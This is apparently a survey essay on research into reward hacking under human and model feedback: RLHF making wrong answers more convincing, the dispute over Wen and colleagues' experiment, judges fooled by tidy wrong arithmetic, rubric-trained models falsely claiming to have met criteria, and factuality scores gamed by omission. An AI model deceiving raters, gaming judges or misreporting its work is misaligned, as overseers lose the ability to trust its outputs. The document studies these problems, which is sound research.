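In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested a stronger form of persuasion than tone. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that people use only ten percent of their brains, and had a model write two replies to each. One reply corrected the misconception and explained why it was wrong, and the other defended it. Five crowdworkers per pair chose the better reply without looking anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions.

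The false replies were unusually good because the researchers had told the model to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 attempts per misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The experiment therefore shows what raters can fall for, but not what ordinary training produces. The ground truth is also questionable in the hardest group, which includes the claim that diets are worse now than they used to be because of processed and junk food. A reasonable rater might defend that claim.

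The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 had similar weaknesses. It scored the convincing falsehood above a bare "I don't think that's right" for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the falsehood, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time. A model trained with this reward model would get more reward for explaining a correction than for just stating it, and would get little extra reward for being right on hard questions.

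MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes a randomised trial that measured beliefs instead of ratings. Deceptive explanations from a language model changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest explanations did.

### What people reward in ordinary comparisons

Those experiments used deliberately created falsehoods. Raters' ordinary votes between models' replies show weaker and less consistent biases. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's preference data and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply raters preferred. But raters also favoured truthful replies, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

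*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examines the same data and two other collections, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred replies were slightly more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreeing was appropriate. Much of the apparent preference for flattery may therefore be a preference for correct agreement.

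Citations can make a claim look checked even when the source doesn't support it. *Search Arena* (2025) analyses votes between models that search the web. Supporting and irrelevant citations raised an answer's chances of winning almost equally, with coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27 in a statistical model of the votes. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Such voters would give a model nearly as much credit for adding irrelevant citations to a false claim as for finding evidence.

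Raters were more critical when judging answers about scientific literature. *SciArena* (2025) reports that its users rewarded supporting citations and penalised irrelevant ones. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), people preferred fewer but more varied citations and marked answers down when in-text citations did not match the reference list. The incentive to hide an error therefore varies with the raters and the task, and knowing raters' biases is not enough to predict whether training will exploit them.

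### RLHF before and after

Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks, without telling a model to deceive anyone. QuALITY is a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person roughly 15 minutes to read. The model picks one of two answers to a question about the passage and argues for its choice. Three to five people who answered without a time limit determined the correct answer. In APPS, a collection of programming problems, the model writes a Python program, which counts as correct if it passes all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

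They trained one model of about 7 billion parameters for each task, and used two different rewards for the reading task:

- **Reading, task-specific reward.** A reward model learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments about QuALITY passages.
- **Reading, general reward.** A reward model learned from about 39,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.
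- **Programming.** The model earned the reward if its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. In a pilot study, raters had written only 2.4 simple tests per program, so this was meant to imitate them. It correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

New raters then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. The 35 raters for the reading task were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The ten raters for the programming task were students with Python experience. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts than for wrong ones.

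| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| False-positive rate before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Share of all verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Raters whose own error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |

Accuracy barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that draws on the experiment, gives the change under the general reward as −1.8. Wen and colleagues report in their abstract that the false-positive rate rose by "24.1%" and "18.3%". These figures are percentage points, since the rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one case and from 29.6% to 47.9% in the other. In relative terms, the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted rose by about 60% in both cases.

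The false-positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't be due to the model failing on different questions. This is the pattern known in the theory as deceptive inflation. The raters also worked at least as hard when checking the trained model. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The evidence is weaker for programming, where there were only ten raters and the rise in their error rates was barely significant (p = 0.049).

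#### What the trained outputs looked like

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but it did so more convincingly after training. Before training, an argument might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which raters easily noticed. After training, its arguments consistently supported the answer it gave. On a question about the funding of open-access journals, it defended a wrong answer with invented statistics about billions in economic gains, and the rater wrote that the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct". In other cases it quoted real fragments of the passage that didn't support the answer, which could mislead even a rater who checked the quotes.

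The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow than the original model's. They also made fewer of the mistakes that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one example, the original model's program was wrong but clearly organised, and the rater spotted a missing condition by reading it. The trained model's program for the same problem was harder to follow, so the rater wrote three tests. It passed all three, but it passed only 32.6% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.1% for the original model's program. Although training used only two fixed tests per problem, the effect carried over to tests that raters wrote themselves.

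#### A control and a failed detector

As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models with the ground truth as the reward. Accuracy rose, and the false-positive rate increased much less than in the main experiment. On the reading task, the models' arguments stayed unconvincing because the reward did not favour persuasion, and raters often answered that they were unsure. This makes it unlikely that reinforcement learning produces convincing errors regardless of the reward.

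The researchers then tried to detect the wrong outputs from the model's internal activations. They adapted a probe developed for "sleeper agents", which are models trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears in the prompt. The probe is based on the difference between the model's activations when the question "Are you a helpful AI?" is followed by "yes" and when it is followed by "no". This difference gives a direction along which to score later outputs. On a sleeper agent, the method scored 99.3% at separating bad programs from good ones, on a scale where 50% is chance. On the RLHF-trained model, it did little better than chance, even after the researchers tried many settings and replaced the direction with a small neural network.

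A sleeper agent switches between two modes of behaviour, which gives a detector a difference to find, but a small coding model that writes a wrong program may have no internal representation of the error. Bottman and Oblomkov had more success with a probe they fitted to the truth of statements in the task itself, so the failure is evidence against this particular detector more than against probing in general.

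### A model that could not see the story

*The Policy Cliff* treats the result as a flaw inherent in standard RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that the set-up was standard. They published their re-examination on the forum LessWrong in December 2025 and then in the blog track of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that this experiment shows how often ordinary RLHF leads models to do so.

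They had planned to build on the original code. When they ran the reading task with the general reward, they reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But each trained model gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues traced this to two features of the code. First, it cut the stories to fit a limit of 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. When they asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to settle the question, it judged that 86–88% did not. Second, the reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument. Without the story, it could reward an argument for sounding right but not for matching the text.

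Guessing between two answers gives an accuracy of 50%. The original model scored about 52% before training and 50% after, so it was guessing throughout, and for most questions it could only guess. Repair was therefore almost unavailable, and masking was the main way left to earn more reward.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. This required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. In the new run, the reward rose along with accuracy, which went from 49% to 72%.

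#### What the ablation shows

Since several things had changed at once, they then ran an ablation to isolate the effect of the missing text. They kept the new model and instructions but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which confirms that a model needs the story to learn to answer correctly, but the reward hacking did not return.

That second finding complicates their summary, which attributes the original reward hacking "entirely" to the missing information. The information was also missing in the ablation, yet the hacking did not occur. Something else they changed must have mattered, but they did not test the new model and the new instructions separately. One possible cause is a tool, described in the new instructions, that marks whether each quotation occurs in the story. If it worked as described, it would have made invented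 quotations, one of the original model's main techniques, much less effective.

Chandna and colleagues also counted a run as reward hacking only if the reward rose while accuracy fell. A model that argued more persuasively while its accuracy stayed the same would not meet this definition, although that is close to what Wen and colleagues observed. Detecting this change requires human raters, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They reran only one of the three settings, and each run with full stories needed eight high-end graphics processors for about three days.

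The re-examination gives less reason to doubt the programming result. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat this training either, but wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

### The original authors' reply

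Wen and colleagues responded in the LessWrong version of the critique (2025). They say they deliberately used flawed reward models to imitate flawed supervision, but never prompted, fine-tuned or explicitly rewarded the model to deceive people. They argue that a hackable reward does not by itself make the resulting behaviour intended, since reward models trained on human preferences are hackable too. They defend the realism of their setup by saying that common training software also truncates text and that many companies can't afford to train on long documents. They hid the story from the reward model because real raters with limited time can't check a long text for every answer.

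This last point has some force, because raters often can't check the source, and this is the situation that the theory of partial views describes. The study also found that the effect carries over from the reward model to people. Arguments optimised against a reward model that did not have the passage still convinced raters who did.

The reply is weaker on what the trained model could see. Limited supervision is a reason to restrict what the rater sees, but not what the model sees. A company might truncate its training documents to save money, but it would then be training a model to answer questions about text the model had never received. Readers of the original paper could hardly have known that the model saw only part of the passage. An appendix omits the passage from the inputs it lists for both the reward models and the trained model, although the trained model did receive part of it.

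The control with the ground truth as reward gives the original paper's interpretation some support. If it used the same shortened stories, then accuracy had at least some room to rise, and the flawed reward did not raise it. Even so, the reading experiment is best taken as evidence that training on flawed ratings makes wrong answers more convincing when right ones are mostly out of reach. It doesn't show what a model does when it could also learn to be right. The programming experiment comes closer to testing this, but it used ten raters and a very simple reward.

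### What a decisive experiment would need

The two teams have tested only two of the four combinations of what the model and the reward model can access in the reading task.

| | Reward model sees the story | Reward model does not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model sees the whole story | Chandna and colleagues: accuracy rises to 72%; no human raters | Not run |
| Trained model sees a fragment | Not run | Wen and colleagues: accuracy at chance, false positives rise. Chandna and colleagues, with a newer model: accuracy near chance; no human raters |

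The top right cell matters most because the model there has everything it needs to answer correctly, but the reward depends only on how the answer looks. A capable model summarising a long file for a hurried reader is in a similar position. If the false-positive rate rose there too, the objection that the model could not have answered correctly would no longer apply. The original effect disappeared when the model and instructions changed, so the experiment would also have to test more than one model and keep the instructions constant.

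People would have to judge the outputs in every cell, and the time they are given should vary. Raters who get three minutes for a passage that takes fifteen to read will almost certainly rely on the argument. If the effect disappeared at thirty minutes, more careful rating would be a remedy; otherwise, developers would need better tools for checking.

As a model improves, its errors become rarer, and people tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) documents this "prevalence effect" in a field experiment, in both individuals and the combined verdicts of groups. The false-positive rate could therefore rise after training even if the remaining errors were no better hidden. To rule this out, researchers should show raters the same proportion of wrong outputs from the model before and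 after training.

Adding raters to each item would not necessarily help. If each rater is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, a majority of three is right with probability

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p)$$

which is higher than $p$ only when $p$ is above one half. In the reading task with the task-specific reward, raters caught 59% of the wrong answers before training and 34.9% after. If all the wrong answers were equally hard to catch, a majority vote would have lowered the first false-positive rate from 41% to 37% but raised the second from 65% to 72%. The vote would have made the trained model's errors even safer.

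*Whose Gold?* (2026) compares crowdworkers with domain experts and finds that they often disagree about individual items, even though both groups rank the models in the same order. An experiment on masking depends on judgments of individual items, so it should use both groups as raters and establish ground truth independently of them.

Finally, the experiment needs enough judgments. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, finds that most comparisons in large preference datasets involve differences too small to detect with the usual number of judgments, so an inconclusive result often means the study had too little data. By the standard formula, about 70 wrong answers from each version of the model give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false-positive rate from 41% to 65%. Detecting a rise from 41% to 46% would take about 1,500 from each. A small study could confirm or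 refute an effect as large as the one Wen and colleagues reported, but it could not show that a well-built training pipeline has no effect.

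## Experiments with language models as judges

Experiments with model judges can use larger samples than most human studies. Researchers can also keep a judge unchanged while a model trains against it, which rules out tired or suspicious raters as an explanation for the results. Most of these experiments use problems with a single right answer, because a program can then check whether each output is correct.

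### A model that grades its own answers

Zhou trained small models on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, without human ratings or an answer key. In each round, a model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems. The same model then judged each answer, accepting or rejecting it based only on the problem, the working and the final answer. Training paired an accepted answer with a rejected answer to the same problem and made the accepted one more likely.

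Zhou then tested the model on 1,319 new problems, using a program to compare every final answer with the correct one. Zhou did not use this check in prompts or training, so the model could not learn to satisfy it. Averaged over three runs on this test, the judge's approval rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. In the run that Zhou reports in most detail, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 65% to 91%. These accepted answers were tidy but contained arithmetic errors. They were also shorter than before, so the model had not gained approval by padding them.

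In a control experiment, Zhou used the same procedure but rewarded the model for matching the correct answer. The gap between approval and accuracy hardly changed, and accuracy rose by about 3 points. This suggests that the judge's reward caused the inflated approval. But the small gain in accuracy also means that the model had little chance to repair its errors. Zhou had deliberately suppressed its reasoning by turning off its thinking mode and asking for a short, structured reply. The same model solves about 93% of these problems when it can reason through them.

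### How large the gap can get

In the notation of the approval formula, the gap between approval $p$ and accuracy $a$ is

$$p-a=(1-a)f-a(1-t)\le 1-a$$

Approval can't exceed 100%, so with any judge, the gap between approval and accuracy is limited to the share of answers the model gets wrong. Zhou makes the empirical claim that this kind of training doesn't change accuracy, so a model's starting accuracy shows how large the gap could become. At 21% accuracy, the limit is 79 points, and the gap reached 73.5. When the model could write out its reasoning, it started at 84% accuracy, so the limit was 16 points, and the gap was 8.6. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, accuracy was 89% and the judge approved slightly fewer answers than were right.

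The gap can be small even when the judge misses many of the remaining errors. In the run with written reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, and the gap was small because there were fewer wrong answers.

### Errors that fool other judges

A model might learn the quirks of the one judge it trains against. Zhou tested this by showing the answers to judges that were not used in training.

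| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, if all three must accept | 44% | 55% |

Every judge accepted more of the wrong answers than before. The rise was smallest for Llama, but Llama also accepted fewer of the right answers (65%, down from 75%), so it was no longer much better than the other judges at telling right answers from wrong ones. The table shows the mildest of the three runs. Averaged across all three, the share of wrong answers accepted by the unanimous panel rose from 44% to 65%.

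Panels help less than one might expect because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers look plausible, and each of two judges accepts 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts half of all wrong answers. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept the same wrong answer 25% of the time, but here both accept it 41% of the time. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, the figure rises to 81%. Zhou proves that any voting rule in which an extra vote never hurts an answer has this weakness, as long as all the judges respond to the same impression of plausibility.

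Using the panel's unanimous verdict as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%. The accuracy of the answers did not change.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou first told the judge to solve the problem itself and to reject the model's answer if uncertain, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, and to accept the model's answer only if the two matched. The judge could still see the model's answer throughout, but it now accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers.

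That test covered 128 problems, so 1.2% is roughly one answer. A larger test covered all 1,319 problems and hid the model's answer until the judge had finished. The rate was almost the same. The judge also accepted 97% of the right answers, so it had not started rejecting answers indiscriminately.

A judge that solves a problem independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its error rate on those problems, which was about 7% here. The judge that was only told to solve the problem had a false-positive rate of 71.9%, so it can't have been working independently. Zhou concludes that seeing the proposed answer biased the judge toward accepting it.

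The comparison does not fully isolate that influence, because the new procedure also replaced the judge's score with an exact-match check. In a later experiment with a Gemma model, the judge that solved problems first also had reasoning turned on and could write up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge could write up to 256. Some of the benefit may have come from the extra computation.

Zhou also used the independent solver as the training reward. The solver accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so the model gained nothing by making errors more convincing. Accuracy still stayed flat, so removing the reward for hiding errors did not lead the model to fix them while it had to answer without reasoning.

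The remedy also works only if the judge can do the task. Zhou showed this on programming problems by selecting among a model's outputs instead of training it. A 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and then judged them. For a single program, approval exceeded the true pass rate by 20 points. For the program the judge rated highest of the 16, the gap was 59 points, although the share that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. When an 8-billion-parameter judge wrote its own solution first, the gap fell from 38 points to 23, but with the small judge this step increased the gap to 64 points because most of that judge's solutions were wrong.

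### When the model can reason

Zhou's largest effects come from small models that could not reason freely. When one of these, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, judged itself, approval rose sharply in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested models that wrote out full solutions to GSM8K problems. The judges were separate models that stayed fixed during training and had no answer key. The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model over 150 steps of reinforcement learning.

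| Source of the reward | Accuracy | Answers approved | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 judge, 1.5 billion parameters | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% | 56% → 98% |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 3 billion | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% | 36% → 78% |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 7 billion | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% | 22% → 54% |
| Correct final answers | 61% → 65% | no judge | no judge |

The last column comes from answers written during training and uses a cut-off at which each judge initially accepted 80% of right answers. In one wrong answer that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, the model correctly worked out that Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter 8 and Quincy 28, but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41.

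This experiment partly answers the objection that the model had no chance to improve. In a larger test with 500 problems, rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 5.4 points, while no judge's rewards produced a detectable gain. Wang also trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model, but it made no clear progress even when rewarded for correct answers, so the objection remains unanswered for that model.

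Across 12 pairings of model and judge, the judges that best told right answers from wrong ones at the start accepted fewer wrong answers at the end than the other judges did. But even the 7-billion-parameter judge came to accept more than twice as many wrong answers as before.

Some judges accept replies with no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a lone colon or the words "Thought process:" often passed as a correct answer, even when the judge had the reference answer. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (*Which Loopholes Get Found?*, 2026) trained models that already produced such replies occasionally, and the models learned to exploit them only on hard problems, where real successes were rare.

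### Claims to have met the rubric

Many requests have no single right answer. For these, developers can have a judge score each answer with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for that request. Under one rubric for a question about how the pH of water depends on temperature, an answer earns 10 points for stating that the pH of pure water changes with temperature and 9 for mentioning that the splitting of water into ions absorbs heat. The reward is the share of available points the answer earns.

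Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, trained models on science questions with such rewards. A 32-billion-parameter judge marked each criterion as met or not met and gave no reasons. The researchers compared two ways of preparing a model for this training:

- **Imitation.** The model learned to copy answers by a larger model, which had the rubric and instructions to score as highly as possible.
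- **Distillation.** The model wrote its own answers, and the larger model, again with the rubric, showed it how likely each possible next word should have been.

After 600 steps of training on the rubric reward, the model prepared by imitation often described an answer instead of giving one. One task asked for a derivation of the Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics, under a spacing constraint. The model left out the derivation, which is avoidance, and hid the omission by falsely claiming to have presented it in full. It also wrote that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it full marks, while the distilled model, which wrote out actual formulas, got 0.648 out of 1.

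To measure how common this was, Wang and colleagues searched the answers for phrases that claimed correctness or compliance. The search flagged 75.2% of answers from the imitation model and 1.7% from the distilled model. The same judge then regraded the flagged answers with new instructions not to give credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text for each criterion about content. The researchers withdrew credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading or a request for an explanation.

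The imitation model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The new instructions caused most of the fall, and checking the quotations lowered the score by only another 0.02. The judge could evidently recognise missing content when instructed to look for it. Under the original instructions, all eight answers to the same prompt received full marks in 41% of cases, so the rubric score gave the model no incentive to produce a real derivation.

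The distilled model's score fell from 0.894 to 0.889, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because only flagged answers could be regraded, which limited the possible drop to less than 0.02. In a separate comparison on held-out science questions, GPT-4o-mini applied a similar evidence rule to every answer. At 7 billion parameters, the distilled model still scored higher, but only by 0.829 to 0.815. Neither procedure had experts check whether the derivations were right.

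Changing the larger model's instructions did not solve the problem. In another run, it was told to write a complete answer, with no mention of maximising the score, and the imitation model learned to produce outlines. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, the imitation model told the reader to "Provide a quantitative example" and to discuss the performance implications, and received 30 points out of 30. By the end of this run, a search for such outlines flagged 42.6% of answers, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

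### What a judge has to see

Stricter instructions help only if the judge has the source material. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) of the firm Hosho gave the same judges the same outputs with and without that material. In one case, an assistant had retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house and answered that they did not settle the question, although one gave a range of 100 to 300 dollars per square foot. The judge found no fault with the answer in three attempts without the passages, but flagged the error when it had them. A judge without the source would have rewarded this false admission of ignorance as honest.

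Three judges assessed 1,100 claims that people had already checked against documents. They scored 56.5% to 58.7% without the documents and 77.5% to 79.5% with them. The score is the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it does not flag, so guessing gives 50%. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but paying more affected the score far less than supplying the documents did.

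Giving a judge more material can lower its score. On news summaries, a judge given the original article scored 76.9%. When Kumar and colleagues added a correct summary written by a person, the score fell to 61.8% because the judge flagged 70% of the correct sentences instead of 31%. They suggest that the judge treated anything missing from the reference summary as unsupported. On questions with a single right answer, however, the judge scored 91.9% with a reference answer and 85.2% with the source.

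This limits where Zhou's remedy is likely to work. A judge that answers first is in effect writing its own reference answer. That suits arithmetic, because the problem contains all the information needed and has only one right answer. It suits summaries less well, because the judge's version would be only one of many acceptable ones. Kumar and colleagues did not test this directly, but when they had a judge restate the source before judging long summaries, its score fell from 70.0% to 66.5%.

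When the judge saw only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source, though it raised slightly more false alarms. For long documents, informed judging could therefore take much less compute.

Kumar and colleagues also had models revise their work in response to a judge's complaints. Before revision, the models met 84% of requirements that a program could check, such as limits on length. After one round of complaints from a judge that had only the response, they met 70%. They met 87% when told only to revise, and 88% after complaints from a judge that had the instructions. Complaints from the judge without the instructions led the models to fix 90 failures but break 331 requirements they had already met. The experiment tested revision without training, but it shows how a judge can add errors while appearing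 to correct them.

The measurements deserve more trust than the theory of regulation that Kumar and colleagues use to explain them. The team wrote down its predictions before the experiments, and only 32 of the 81 it tested met the thresholds it had set.

### Graders of mathematical proofs

Proofs in ordinary language are harder to grade than final answers, because a phrase like "it clearly follows" can hide a missing step. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that after one false intermediate claim, each later step can be valid in itself and show no outward sign of the error.

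*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven model graders with 48 human experts on more than 1,300 model-written proofs for university-level problems. The graders passed between 38.0% (GPT-5.2 Pro) and 74.8% (Llama 4 Maverick) of the flawed proofs. In one proof, the solver assumed a graph was finite so that its induction would end, although the problem allowed arbitrary graphs. Experts deducted heavily for such assumptions, while the model graders often gave partial credit for a persuasive structure. These graders date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be stricter.

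The graders tended to overrate proofs in combinatorics and underrate them in complex analysis, where some graders required more detail on standard steps that experts accepted. A rubric that also penalised unproved use of advanced theorems did not bring GPT-5.2 Pro's grades closer to the experts' grades. But the experts had not used that rubric, so there was little reason to expect closer agreement.

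Rubrics can introduce a weakness when a grader adds up points for separate steps. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a proof that set up its graph incorrectly, so its main theorem did not apply. An ordinary model grader still gave credit for the later steps. Repeated gradings produced similar marks, so a majority vote would not have caught the mistake.

Models also tend to overrate their own proofs. According to *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), a model asked to write a proof and assess it in the same reply tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier found faults.

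These results show how many flawed proofs could earn a reward, but not whether training makes them more common. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *QED-Nano* that it need not. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model against a grader that had a marking scheme for each problem, including lists of claims that earn nothing. During this stage, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 67.5% on a separate set of problems with checkable final answers, a type of question the training had not included, so at least part of the improvement was real.

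An experienced member of the team also read a sample of the proofs and found no clear reward hacking. This check was limited because it compared the reader's marks with those of Gemini 3 Pro, not with those of the model that supplied the training reward. The reader and Gemini agreed on most problems. Their one large disagreement was over a long computation for a 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problem. The reader found an algebraic error in the computation and too many gaps for a rigorous proof.

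## Experiments on factual writing: vagueness, hedging and omission

An arithmetic answer is right or wrong as a whole, but a biography or a medical explanation makes dozens of separate claims. A model can therefore raise its score by choosing which claims to make, without learning anything new. In the experiments below, a program usually checks every claim against documents or web pages, so it is more likely to catch a plausible falsehood than the judges in the last section were. Most of the problems come from avoidance, where the model removes false claims but also leaves out part of what the reader asked for.

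### Scoring a text claim by claim

Programs such as FActScore and VeriScore use a language model to split a text into short statements that can each be true or false. They then search Wikipedia or the web for evidence and use a model to check whether the evidence supports each statement. The text's factual precision is the share of its statements that are supported.

Suppose a text makes 20 claims and 14 are true, so its precision is 70%. If the model drops five true claims and five false ones, nine of the remaining ten are true, and precision rises to 90%. The reader sees five fewer errors but also loses five correct facts, and can't tell from the text that anything is missing.

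Dropping a claim raises a text's expected precision whenever the claim is less likely to be true than the text's average claim. This threshold rises as the text improves. At 70% precision, dropping a claim with a 67% chance of being true raises expected precision, and at 90%, so does dropping one with an 85% chance. Expected precision is highest when the text contains only the claim to which the model assigns the highest probability.

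Coverage is harder to score because nobody has a list of all the facts a good answer could contain. Researchers often just count the supported claims, or compare that count with a fixed target.

The checks also make mistakes. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) had two team members label 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. It accepts few false claims but rejects many true ones for lack of evidence, which creates a further incentive for a model to leave out obscure facts. Checking biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points.

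### Shorter answers

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave a long answer a reward of 1 if the checker found support for every claim in it, and 0 otherwise. This favours brevity even more than rewarding precision does. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, an answer with five claims is free of errors 77% of the time, and an answer with 20 claims only 36%. The researchers deducted up to 0.2 points for thin answers, but in this example, cutting the answer from 20 claims to five raises the expected reward by about 0.4 before the deduction.

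The table shows the two models before and after training. The last column is the number of claims multiplied by the share that were true.

| Model and task | Claims per answer | Share true | True claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, questions about a supplied document | 14.2 → 5.4 | 85% → 94% | 12.1 → 5.1 |
| MiMo-7B, biographies | 19.7 → 11.3 | 19% → 27% | 3.8 → 3.1 |
| MiMo-7B, other long factual answers | 23.3 → 15.9 | 85% → 91% | 19.7 → 14.5 |
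| Qwen3-4B, questions about a supplied document | 8.5 → 4.2 | 84% → 93% | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, biographies | 16.6 → 8.0 | 29% → 76% | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, other long factual answers | 22.6 → 14.7 | 90% → 97% | 20.3 → 14.3 |

Precision rose in all six rows, but the number of true claims fell in five of them. The exception, Qwen's biographies, was a real improvement, since the average answer went from about 12 false claims to 2 and gained one true claim. Qwen also learned to decline about 30% of the biography questions, which counts as disclosure.

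Wang and colleagues tried two more ways to keep answers from becoming too short. One gave a reward when a judge found the answer better and more informative than the untrained model's. This hardly increased the number of claims, and they suspect the judge still rated short, accurate answers above long ones full of errors. The other rewarded the model for making as many claims as it had before training. Answers grew longer but were less accurate than those of any other variant on all three tasks.

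Amatya and colleagues found a more extreme case when they retrained an 8-billion-parameter model with each of five published methods for improving factuality. One method, FAITH, uses short questions with short answers. When asked for a biography, the resulting model wrote a sentence or less, with an average of 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12 for the original model. It still had the highest precision on biographies, 37.4% compared with 35.1% for the original model, but it came last by a wide margin on a combined score that also counts coverage.

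### True statements about something else

Rewarding detail as well as precision can counter brevity, but it can also lead a model to supply detail that nobody wanted. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes an early run in which the model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that specific details about his work were not readily available, and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law, so the answer was high in both precision and detail.

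Their reward for an answer with $T$ claims, $F$ of them supported, is

$$\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,J$$

where $J$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much detail and relevance count. The extra 1 in the first denominator avoids division by zero, but it also weakens the incentive to be brief. A single true claim earns only 1/2, while 50 true claims earn 50/51.

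They trained Llama-3.1-8B with several versions of this reward and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The last column shows how each model's answers compared with the untrained model's, according to GPT-4o.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
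| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

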